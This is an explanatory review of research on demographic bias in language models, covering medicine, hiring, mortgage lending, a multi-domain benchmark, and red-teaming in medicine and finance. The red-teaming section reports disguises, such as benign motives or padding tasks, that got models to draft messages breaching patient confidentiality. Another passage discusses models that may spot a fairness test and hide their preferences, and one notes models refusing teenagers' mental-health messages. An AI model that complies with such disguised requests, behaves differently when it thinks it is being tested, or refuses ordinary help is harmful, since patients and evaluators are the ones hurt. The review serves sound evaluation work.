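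Random variation between runs affects these studies less than those that report only flip rates, because it tends to cancel out in a net gap. Levartovsky and colleagues asked each question only once, but with 100 cases and ten models, they had 1,000 answers for each label and question. Random variation alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points between two groups of that size. McCalla and colleagues repeated 192 of their cases on eight models at a slightly different randomness setting, and 97.5% of the diagnoses stayed the same. Diagnoses hardly ever change in clear cases, which made up half of the repeated set, so the figure for the ambiguous cases was probably closer to 95%. Changes in about 5% of diagnoses are far too few to explain a gap of 37 points.

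Yang and colleagues found that harmless rewording can also change many answers, so the 19% flip rate for the HIV model is harder to interpret without a similar check.

A large number of answers can also make results look more precise than they are. Liu and colleagues' 45,600 answers all concern the same 19 cases, with 2,400 answers for each. These answers show very precisely how three models treat those cases, but another 19 cases might give different results. The insurance gap is convincing mainly because it was significant in 16 separate cases.

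Testing many labels also makes it more likely that some results will be significant by chance. With 33 labels and four questions, the gastroenterology study made 132 comparisons with the control. If labels had no effect, about seven of these would be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. Levartovsky and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, McCalla and colleagues, and Rickman all used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported as significant, but does not change the size of the estimates. The largest of the 132 estimates is likely to be partly luck, so a repeat of the study would probably find a smaller effect for that label.

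### Published findings and the missing comparison with doctors

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and found that 22 reported bias, including gender bias in 15 of 16 studies and racial or ethnic bias in 10 of 11. These figures count studies, so one in which a model treated patients differently in 1% of cases would count the same as one in which it did so in half. The review also covers much more than medical recommendations, including the adjectives that Spanish-language models associate with women and the advice that models give to students.

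The count of 10 out of 11 studies finding racial bias seems too high. The review's own summary of results lists three studies, not one, that found no significant racial bias: one in health-related texts, one in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy, and one in its diagnoses. The reviewers also warn that studies without a positive finding are less likely to be published. In seven of the 24 studies, they judged that the researchers had not adequately addressed other possible explanations for the results, or had left unclear whether they had.

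Only one of the studies they describe, by Ito and colleagues, compared racial patterns in a model's diagnoses with those in human doctors' diagnoses. It found no significant difference in GPT-4's accuracy between racial and ethnic groups. Most of the newer studies also lack this comparison. The *Nature Medicine* researchers did check the models' recommendations against doctors' judgment, which can show that a patient did not need a scan or a psychiatric referral. To learn whether doctors would be less biased than the models, researchers would have to give doctors the labelled cases too. Each doctor should see only one version of a case, since anyone who saw both would guess the purpose of the test.

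Models may share clinicians' biases on some patient attributes but not others. McCalla and colleagues cite research in which clinicians diagnosed depression more often in women than in men with identical symptoms. The models they tested diagnosed it less often in women, in 37.4% of answers compared with 49.1% for men. On income, the models followed the clinical stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect the wealthy.

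## Paired-applicant tests in hiring, lending and other decisions

Hiring research offers a comparison with human decisions that most medical tests lack. For more than 20 years, economists have sent employers invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counted the replies. Researchers can now give a language model the same kind of applications and compare the gap in how it treats the names with the gap in employers' replies.

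### How employers treat matched résumés

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran the best-known early experiment by answering newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, received 50% more callbacks than equivalent applicants with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024).

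Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies, with four Black-white pairs for each job. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. The contact rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for distinctively Black names than for distinctively white ones, a gap equal to about 9% of the average rate for Black applicants.

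Employers contacted men and women equally often on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap in contact rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. Racial discrimination also varied by company, and the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

An applicant rejected by one biased employer may do better at the next. But if both employers screen with the same language model, the second application faces the same bias, so even a small bias in a widely used model could matter.

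### The same test on fourteen models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) closely followed Kline and colleagues' design. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and their names came from the lists used in the field experiments. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

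Fourteen models from eight companies judged every pair. In a second test, 13 of the models judged 48,048 pairs of men and women of the same race. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured White or male applicants, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female applicants. The study's release dates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B are too early, so the table gives the actual dates.

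| Model | Released | Answered "yes" in race test | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
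| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

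Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White applicants, by 2.12 points. This gap is almost the same as the one among employers, which Kline and colleagues' main estimate puts at 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's gap was larger than the employers', but they put the employers' gap at 1.6 points.

Nine of the other 13 models significantly favoured Black applicants. Two of these results, for Gemini and Grok, are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The remaining four models showed no significant racial gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten models favoured women, and Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap.

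The same gap in percentage points can correspond to different changes in odds. GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" for 91% of applicants, so it must have rejected about 10% of the Black applicants and 8% of the White ones. A Black name lowered the odds of a "yes" by about 23%. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, where most applicants heard nothing, a Black name lowered the odds of contact by about 12%.

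When a model selects few people, a gap of a few percentage points can produce a low impact ratio (the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's). American regulators apply a four-fifths test, which treats a selection procedure as suspect if this ratio is below 0.8. Claude 3 Haiku selected 25% of applicants, and its gender gap implies rates of about 22% for men and 28% for women. The ratio is 0.79, so the model would fail the test on gender, but all its racial gaps would pass comfortably.

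### Working out the GPT-3.5 result

Most pairs reveal nothing about a model's preference because both applicants get the same answer. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in only 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, a flip rate of 5.8%. It chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The net gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%

If names had no consistent effect, each of the 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss, and the model would choose about 698 applicants of each race. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from an even one. With *b* pairs going one way and *c* the other, the statistic is

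χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so a value of 186 leaves practically no doubt that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names in this test.

GPT-5.4-mini changed its answer more often, in 7.4% of pairs, but the changes favored each group about equally often. It chose only the White applicant in 871 pairs and only the Black applicant in 904, which gives a McNemar statistic of about 0.6. Comparing the two models by flip rate would wrongly suggest that the newer one was more biased.

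The net gap also hides inconsistency in GPT-oss-120b's decisions. The model accepted 13% of applicants and gave different answers in 11.7% of pairs, so when it accepted one applicant, it accepted the identical applicant with the other name only a little over half the time. Its decisions on borderline applicants were close to random, though they barely favoured either race. Gao and colleagues did not test pairs of two White names or two Black names, so we cannot tell from their results whether the changes had anything to do with race.

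### What a one-word answer can miss

Gao and colleagues' prompt gave the model very little information about the job or the applicant. The posting included only the company, job title, location and date, with no required qualifications. The applicant was described in a short structured profile instead of a full résumé. The researchers also switched off the reasoning that the GPT-5 models can do before answering. An employer's system would probably supply much more information and might leave reasoning on.

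The test's settings may also affect the answers more than names do. GPT-oss-120b's answer was yes for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, even though both tests used the same postings and the same kind of profile. Gao and colleagues do not explain this 32-point difference, which is far larger than any demographic gap they report.

Gao and colleagues attribute the change since 2023 to the later stages of training, in which developers teach models how to behave. This is plausible, but only one model in the study dates from 2023. They also report that models favouring Black applicants tend to favour women, which would fit a common cause. However, this correlation depends on GPT-3.5-turbo and is close to zero among the other 12 models with results for both tests.

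A yes-or-no answer can even hide differences in qualifications. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked in *Can AI Judge You?* whether companies in India could rely on language models to screen applicants. They wrote a baseline résumé for each of 14 jobs, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, and made versions with required qualifications removed or preferred ones added. Four models judged each of the 210 résumés 20 times.

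When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from résumés, the model Nemotron-3-Ultra gave a lower score out of 100 for all 14 jobs but shortlisted the weaker résumé less often for only two. Another model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the weaker résumé every time. If removing three required qualifications barely changes the answers to a yes-or-no question, the effect of a name could easily go undetected.

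### Caste and ethnicity in the Indian audit

Roy and colleagues also created 80 named versions of each résumé. They compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects, with other surnames. They found that surname group had no significant effect on scores or shortlisting.

Some individual scores differed greatly. GPT-oss-120b scored the same weakened résumé at 55 for "Pooja Nadar", whose surname belongs to the protected group in this test, and at 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". Nemotron showed the opposite gap on a legal résumé, scoring it at 78 for "Sneha Yadav" and 55 for "Sneha Jha". Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and with thousands of scores, some pairs will differ widely by chance. The examples still show why it is risky for an employer to rely on a score from a single run.

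A separate test used 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron showed 29. In one of them, the same surgeon's résumé received a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Roy and colleagues report little or no bias in any of the models, which understates the differences in Nemotron's scores.

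The models produced strongly stereotyped names when Roy and colleagues asked them to invent names for people in various jobs. Fewer than 1 in 400 of the invented orthopaedic surgeons were women, compared with more than 90% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists. Surnames from the protected castes and tribes made up 8% to 11% of the total, although these groups are about 29% of the population. Even so, the models showed no consistent caste penalty when they assessed résumés, so stereotypes in generated text are weak evidence about hiring decisions.

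### The effect of an applicant's place in the list

Recruiters often compare applicants instead of judging them one at a time. When Roy and colleagues showed the four models a stronger and a weaker résumé together, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron chose it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest applicant was most likely to be chosen when listed last.

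Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found the opposite, a small advantage for the applicant listed first. The two studies used different models, prompts and applications. An employer can shuffle the applicants and average the results of several runs, since it cannot assume that a model favours a particular end of the list and adjust for that.

Vohra and Ravikiran mainly asked whether the format of a test changes the direction of bias. Lukk (2026) had reported such a reversal in charitable aid, where models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same pattern in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They chose their main test before collecting any data, so they could not pick the most striking result afterwards.

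They paired each of 12 base applications per field with 40 names associated with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing.

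In hiring, acceptance rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. Ratings on the five-point scale were 0.047 points higher for Black applicants. This difference would be barely significant on its own, but not after the correction. It is very small and in the same direction as most of Gao and colleagues' results.

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether their method could detect bias by adding artificial penalties to the triage rankings. The method estimated a penalty of 0.50 places at 0.48, but it could not reliably detect penalties of 0.10 places or less. With extra data, they could rule out a hiring penalty as large as the 0.067 places that Lukk had found for Asian applicants for aid. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

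The yes-or-no result warrants caution despite its small margin of error, because most of the 12 applications were probably clear acceptances or clear rejections. With 600 answers for each racial group, the margin could be that small only if the models almost always gave the same answer to a given application, whatever the name. The eating-disorder cases in medicine showed that demographic effects can be large in ambiguous cases and absent in clear ones.

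### When the applications are identical

Vohra and Ravikiran allowed tied rankings, and every model ranked all four applications equally whenever they were identical except for names signalling race. The models may have recognised a test of bias and hidden their preferences. When asked what such a request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time without any prompting.

However, the models also declared a tie in every group of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those requests fairness tests just as often. A tie may be the correct answer to four otherwise identical applications, and it doesn't show what a model would do if it had to choose one.

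To get around this, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed stronger and weaker applications and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. The models never judged these applications to be tied, and they spontaneously described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests. When the question offered "a test of fairness" as one of five answers, the models chose it for 70% of the requests. They also chose it for 74% of requests with similar groups of applications that had no racial differences, so most of the apparent recognition came from the wording of the question.

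In these mixed groups, applicants who appeared first ranked 0.11 places higher. This effect was about twice the largest demographic effect when both were measured in standard deviations, although the data are insufficient to determine which is larger. The advantage of appearing first is arbitrary, and it would also be discriminatory if an employer sorted applicants by something related to race or sex before giving them to the model.

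The study illustrates how easily a paired test can fail. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, one version appeared to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. They then found that their schedule had attached Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, while those with White names averaged 3.39. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording fell to 0.01 points.

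### Older findings from résumé-matching software

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found racial and gender disparities in models that retrieve the résumés closest to a job description. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) describe these disparities as similar to those in older hiring algorithms.

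Differences in method probably explain much of the contrast with Gao and colleagues' results. Retrieval software ranks résumés by their embedding similarity to the job description. A name is part of the résumé's text, so it can change the ranking. The software does not follow instructions to judge applicants fairly, and it usually lacks the training that teaches chat models to avoid discrimination. A similarity score also records small differences that would disappear in a yes-or-no answer. Wilson and Caliskan's results therefore remain relevant to employers that still use such software but are poor evidence about current chat models.

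Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, tested a newer matching model of this type. They used 100 invented candidates for five jobs and added signals of characteristics such as sex, age and disability. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the study's limits for every signal. Two other measures, rank changes and ranking quality, gave borderline warnings, one of them for résumés with no added signal. They did not vary race, so their results do not contradict Wilson and Caliskan's findings on race.

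### Mortgage recommendations

In lending, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger gap against Black applicants. The study used 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022, each in six versions that combined two races with credit scores of 640, 715 and 790. GPT-4 Turbo received the loan amount, property value, income, debts, credit score, state and race. It had to recommend approval or denial and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

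The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 points higher. The gaps grew as credit scores fell:

| Credit score | Gap in approval, points | Gap in interest rate, points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Low (about 654) | 13.3 | 0.47 |

For an average loan of $334,000, the larger interest gap would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 over 30 years. Bowen and colleagues calculate that being Black reduced the chance of approval as much as having a credit score about 120 points lower. Elsewhere they give the figure as 52 points, so the conversion to credit score is less certain than the approval gap.

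The four-fifths test would not catch this disparity because the models in the experiments recommended approval for most applications, 87% to 95% on average. Even at 87%, an 8.5-point gap means approval rates of about 83% for Black applicants and 91% for white applicants. The impact ratio is then 0.91, above the test's 0.8 threshold, but Black applicants are denied about twice as often (17% versus 9%).

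Bowen and colleagues found similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. They also found disparities when they removed the race label and used names or cities to suggest race, so leaving race off the form would not necessarily solve the problem.

Differences in risk do not seem to justify the model's recommendations. In a separate set of approved loans, Black and white borrowers had similar rates of late payment. After adjusting for credit risk, Bowen and colleagues found that real lenders had charged the two groups similar interest rates. The model also recommended similar rates when it was not given the borrower's race, but it recommended substantially higher rates for Black borrowers when it was.

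Human lenders also appear less biased than GPT-4 Turbo on approvals. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reports that racial gaps in denials fell to one or two percentage points after adjustment for observable risk. Risk factors that the researchers could not observe directly explained at least part of the remaining gap. This comparison is rougher than the one for hiring because the human figures come from real applicants instead of matched pairs.

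Bowen and colleagues then repeated the first experiment with the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The gap in approvals disappeared at every credit score, and the gap in interest rates fell by 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 points. A bank that checked only approvals would conclude that the instruction had solved the problem, while its Black customers would still be charged higher interest rates.

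The mortgage experiment dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in credit approvals with their five models, and Black applicants received slightly higher ratings. But Vohra and Ravikiran signalled race only through names, while Bowen and colleagues' main test stated it outright. The two studies used different kinds of loan application, so comparing them cannot show how much of the improvement comes from better models.

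GPT-4 Turbo's results also complicate the idea that models stopped favouring white people after 2023. Bowen and colleagues used a version from January 2024, two months before the first model in Gao and colleagues' study with no significant racial gap. The same model might also favour Black applicants for jobs and white applicants for loans, but nobody has tested GPT-4 Turbo in both settings with the same names and prompts.

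### Comparing nine fields in one benchmark

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tried to find out whether a model that is fair in one field is fair in others. They tested eight models on 12 datasets from nine fields and converted each result into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fairest. They weighted the scores by how much harm a biased answer could do. Medicine, mental health, law and recruitment got a weight of 3; education, translation and recommendations (of films, for example) got 2; and news summaries and general chatbots got 1.

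If *s* is the score on a dataset and *w* is its weight, the overall score is

100 × (sum of *w* × *s*) / (sum of *w*)

Fields with more datasets also have more weight in the overall score. Medicine and mental health have two datasets each and contribute 22% each, while law and recruitment contribute 11% each. The table gives the overall scores and four of the individual scores. The medical column covers exam questions that mention the patient's gender or ethnicity.

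| Model | Medicine | Law | Hiring | Education | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3B | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 44.2 |
| Llama 1B | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 43.3 |
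| Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 41.6 |

No model did well in every field. The model rankings for law and hiring were nearly opposite, with a correlation of about −0.9 between the two columns. Mekky and colleagues conclude that fairness does not carry over predictably from one field to another, and that anyone deploying a model should test it in the field where it will be used.

The weighting has less effect than Mekky and colleagues suggest. They report that it lowers GPT-4.1 from second place and reduces Claude 4's lead from 16 points to two. But their unweighted scores are not the plain averages of the 12 published results. For Claude 4, they give 76.3, while the plain average is 60.9. Compared with the plain averages, the weighting only swaps second place with third and seventh with eighth, and changes no score by more than about three points.

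The individual scores can also make small differences look large. In the medical column, Claude 4 scores 0.81 and Llama 3B scores 0.18, but adding the patient's background changed Claude 4's accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points and Llama 3B's by 1.8. That is a difference of one point, or about three questions in a set of about 300.

### Why weak models looked fair in law

The legal test used 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each model had to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the country had violated. Mekky and colleagues compared the quality of the predictions by the applicant's sex and age and by whether the case was against an Eastern European country. The groups contain different cases, so this is not a paired test, and one group's cases may be harder.

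Prediction quality differed little by sex but substantially by country. Claude 4's F1 score, averaged over the possible violations, was 49.6 for one group of countries and about 67.6 for the other. Across the five larger models, the gap ranged from about 11 to 21 points. A lawyer using such a model to decide which cases to take could underestimate the claims of applicants from one part of Europe.

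The three Llama models had much smaller differences and therefore the best fairness scores in law, but they were also very bad at the task, with average F1 scores between 12 and 25. When a model is wrong about nearly every case, its scores can't differ much between groups. Relative to its average score, Llama 1B's difference between groups of countries was about as large as o4-mini's, which was the largest of all. The Llama models' low scores account for much of the negative correlation between fairness in law and fairness in hiring.

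In a hiring test, Mekky and colleagues paired 500 real, anonymised résumés with technology jobs and added a phrase such as "Arab female software engineer". The models from Anthropic and OpenAI changed 9% to 11% of their decisions, compared with 37% for Llama 1B. They do not report how often the models changed their decisions when the input stayed the same, or which groups benefited. The results therefore show that the small models were unreliable, but not that they discriminated.

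Refusals lowered some of the other scores. On messages about stress and mental health, Llama 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts, often when the message described the writer as a minor. Mekky and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety filters. A refusal still leaves a teenager without help that an adult would get, but it needs a different remedy than a model underestimating teenagers' distress.

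Even within a single education task, a model could be fair in one role and biased in the other. Acting as either the student or the teacher, the models chose material of varying difficulty for students of different backgrounds. On a measure where zero means no gender difference, GPT-4.1 scored 0.00 as the student and 0.57 as the teacher, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.83 as the student and 0.07 as the teacher. A school that compared the models in only one role could therefore choose the more biased model for the other.

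## Adversarial tests in medicine and finance

Most of the tests described so far give a model a fixed set of cases. In an adversarial test, also called red-teaming, the tester tries to make the model fail. If the model handles a request properly, the tester rewords it or adds misleading context, and stops only when the model fails or after a set number of attempts. A high failure rate in such a test means that failures are easy to find, but it does not measure how often hospital staff would encounter one.

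Suppose a model mishandles a request in 2% of the ways someone might word it. A user who asks once has a 2% chance of seeing a failure. A tester who tries *k* random wordings on the same model will find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is about 10% for five tries and 87% for 100. The typical rate of 2% is appropriate for estimating harm from everyday work. The higher, worst-case rate matters when an intruder is determined to get private information, because they can also keep trying.

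### Requests that would break patient confidentiality

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, first posted August 2025) tested 15 models using automated attackers, language models that rewrite a request to make another model fail. In the tests based on medical exam questions, the attacker had up to five rounds and chose each change after seeing the model's earlier answers. The privacy and fairness tests used a fixed set of four kinds of change.

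The privacy part began with the 81 direct requests mentioned earlier. In one, an oncologist asks for an email disclosing a patient's diagnosis and chemotherapy dates to her landlord. Others involve copying the wrong patient into an email or giving a colleague's test results to a curious doctor. Complying would violate HIPAA or the GDPR.

| Test | Models | Average violation rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct request | 15 | 86.5% |
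| Direct request, with an instruction to follow HIPAA and the GDPR | 15 | 66.8% |
| The same instruction, after attempts to disguise the request | 10 | 91% |

The 86.5% rate comes from one attempt per request, so repeated attacks did not inflate it. It is high partly because every scenario was designed to make the model fail. The requests also included an instruction to output only the text, which left no room for a warning, but removing that instruction lowered the rate only to 84.0%.

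For the last row, Pan and colleagues disguised requests that the models had handled safely, for example by giving them a well-meaning motive or surrounding them with other tasks. Each disguise succeeded 27% to 49% of the time on average, but together they brought the violation rate to 91%. The increase was larger than the table suggests because the researchers left out five models that had already failed more than 90% of the time despite the privacy instruction. The other ten must have averaged only 50% to 55% before the disguises.

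In most of the examples that Pan and colleagues publish, the user supplies the patient's details and the model drafts a message that would send them to the wrong person or through an unsafe channel. The model reveals nothing the user did not already know. The breach happens only if the user sends the message, so a clinician who noticed the problem could still prevent it by deleting the draft.

Some requests were also much easier to recognise as improper than others. Most people could see the problem with the landlord's email without legal training. But all 15 models failed when a junior doctor asked them to write a Telegram message consulting a senior colleague about a patient's rash. Doctors may consult each other about treatment, so the model had to object to the app or to the inclusion of the patient's name, date of birth and record number.

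### How accurate the privacy judge was

GPT-4o classified each response by whether it violated the patient's privacy. Two physicians independently labelled 200 of the responses and disagreed on only four. GPT-4o matched their agreed labels on 186 of the 200 (93%). Even if all 14 errors were false alarms, GPT-4o would have overstated the violation rate in that sample by only seven percentage points. Its errors therefore cannot explain most of the 86.5% violation rate, unless it was much less accurate on the direct requests than on the sample.

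Pan and colleagues also tried a program that used fixed rules to search for identifying details. It agreed with the physicians on 81% of the responses, which they take as further support for the high violation rate, but this support is weak. If violations were as common in the sample as among the direct requests, a program that labelled every response a violation would have agreed with the physicians about 86% of the time.

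### Medical models against general ones

Two of the 15 models, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-o1, were medical. MedGemma is Google's medical version of its general model Gemma 3, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of medical training. Both MedGemma and Gemma 3 violated privacy more than 90% of the time, even when instructed to follow the law. HuatuoGPT-o1 and the general model DeepSeek-R1 failed on all 81 requests once the disguises were added. Claude Sonnet 4, also a general model, had the lowest violation rate under attack, at 72.8%.

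Two medical models are too few to support a general conclusion, but the result agrees with MedPriv-Bench, where medical specialisation did not improve privacy either. All 15 models date from June 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

### What the 81% fairness figure measures

The summary of Pan and colleagues' study reports that "cognitive-bias priming" altered clinical recommendations in 81% of fairness tests. Cognitive-bias priming means adding a sentence that encourages a common reasoning error, such as relying too heavily on a recent case or on a senior doctor's opinion. The patient's identity stayed the same, so the 81% figure does not measure how often models treated patients differently by race or income.

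Each of the 415 multiple-choice questions combined a clinical note with the patient's own account. The attacker changed one thing at a time, and the researchers counted a failure whenever the model's answer changed:

| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---:|
| A sentence that primes an error of reasoning | 81.1% |
| The patient's emotional tone | 24.1% |
| The patient's identity | 24.0% |
| The patient's language or style | 23.9% |
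| At least one of the four | about 87% |

The 24.0% figure bears most directly on discrimination. The language changes are also relevant, since they included African American English and limited English. The 81.1% figure measures how easily a model can be swayed. Following a senior doctor's suggestion is not always a mistake when the case gives little other information, and Pan and colleagues ask whether a medical model should be immune to every such suggestion.

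Counting a question as failed if any of the four changes alters the answer raises the total failure rate. If three changes each altered 24% of answers independently, 56% of questions would fail. Here, priming changed so many answers that the other three changes added only about six points, so the combined 87% mostly reflects priming.

Even the 24.0% is not a typical rate, because the attacker saw the model's original answer to each question and picked, from 16 labels such as "very low income patient" and "gay patient", the one it thought most likely to change that answer. Physicians adapted 304 of the questions from the *Nature Medicine* study of emergency patients, and Pan and colleagues explain in the original version of their paper that they kept the items that most readily exposed inequity. The questions also omitted clinical detail by design. Earlier studies found larger demographic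 differences in ambiguous cases, so the same labels would probably change fewer answers in well-documented ones.

The researchers recorded whether the answer changed but not which patients benefited, so the 24.0% figure measures how often answers changed, not the net difference between groups. A homeless patient might have received more urgent care, less urgent care or a different treatment. Some changes could also be reasonable, such as keeping a patient in hospital because he has nowhere to recover.

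### The missing plain repeat

Pan and colleagues did not report how often answers in the fairness test changed when they repeated a question without editing it. They repeated the exam-question test and a test based on health conversations three times on three models, and the failure rates had standard deviations of 0.5 to 5.3 percentage points. The overall rates in those tests were therefore fairly stable, but individual answers can change between runs even when the overall rate stays the same.

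The researchers reduced the effect of random variation in the fairness test by asking every question five times, at the lowest randomness setting where the model allowed it, and using the most common answer. If a model picks one of two options 80% of the time, two single answers would disagree 32% of the time, but two majority answers, each taken from five responses, would disagree only 11% of the time.

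Majority voting does not remove a model's sensitivity to harmless changes in wording. Yang and colleagues tested a paraphrased version for comparison, but Pan and colleagues did not, and their fairness results suggest that one would have been useful. Separate changes to the patient's identity, tone and language altered almost exactly the same share of answers. This could happen if many questions were so close that almost any edit would change the answer, though the similarity could also be a coincidence. Without the comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the 24.0% reflects discrimination and how much reflects general instability.

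### High averages and complete failures

Average scores can make the same kind of model look very safe. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 690 difficult medical scenarios and scored the answers from 0 to 1. The researchers all work for John Snow Labs, which sells medical AI. The scenarios were adversarial in that they contained prepared complications, such as missing or conflicting details, but the researchers did not keep searching for a failure.

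Average scores ranged from 0.791 to 0.984. Three models scored 0 on at least one scenario, including Claude Opus 4.1, which averaged 0.973. Feier and colleagues argue that worst cases matter more than averages in medicine, because one missed emergency can outweigh many good answers. That is a good reason to investigate every zero, but a minimum score is a poor way to compare models, because a single bad answer in 690 can produce a zero and a longer test makes one more likely.

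On fairness, they report "10–20% error amplification" when demographic details changed, but don't give the error rates before and after. The average fairness score was 0.95, which is 0.05 short of perfect. If the increase is relative, that shortfall grew only to about 0.055 or 0.06. If it means 10 to 20 percentage points, the shortfall at least tripled.

The scoring may also have missed some unfair answers. GPT-5 did the initial scoring, including for its own answers, and ranked second. Human reviewers checked 10% of the answers and found unjustified differences in recommendations between demographic groups, which GPT-5 had not always detected.

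### Guardrails in financial services

In finance, the main adversarial study, *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether general-purpose guardrails catch the risks that matter to investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers. A guardrail is a program, separate from the model, that reads a request or an answer and flags it if it breaks a rule. Bloomberg researchers presented the study at the fairness conference FAccT. It excludes consumer lending, so it has no bearing on the mortgage results.

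Gehrmann and colleagues list 14 risk categories. Some are specific to finance, such as market abuse and unsuitable investment advice, while others apply widely, such as defamation and offensive language. Two categories concern privacy. One covers personal information, including addresses, health conditions and political affiliation, and the other covers confidential disclosures, such as a company's unannounced products. Discrimination includes openly prejudiced language and language that reinforces an existing bias.

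The test data came from four events at which security specialists, engineers and finance staff attacked systems that answer financial questions using news and company filings. At least three people labelled each item, except for 2,337 items labelled by two subject-matter experts. The data included 10,400 requests, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 answers, 772 of them unsafe. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should flag.

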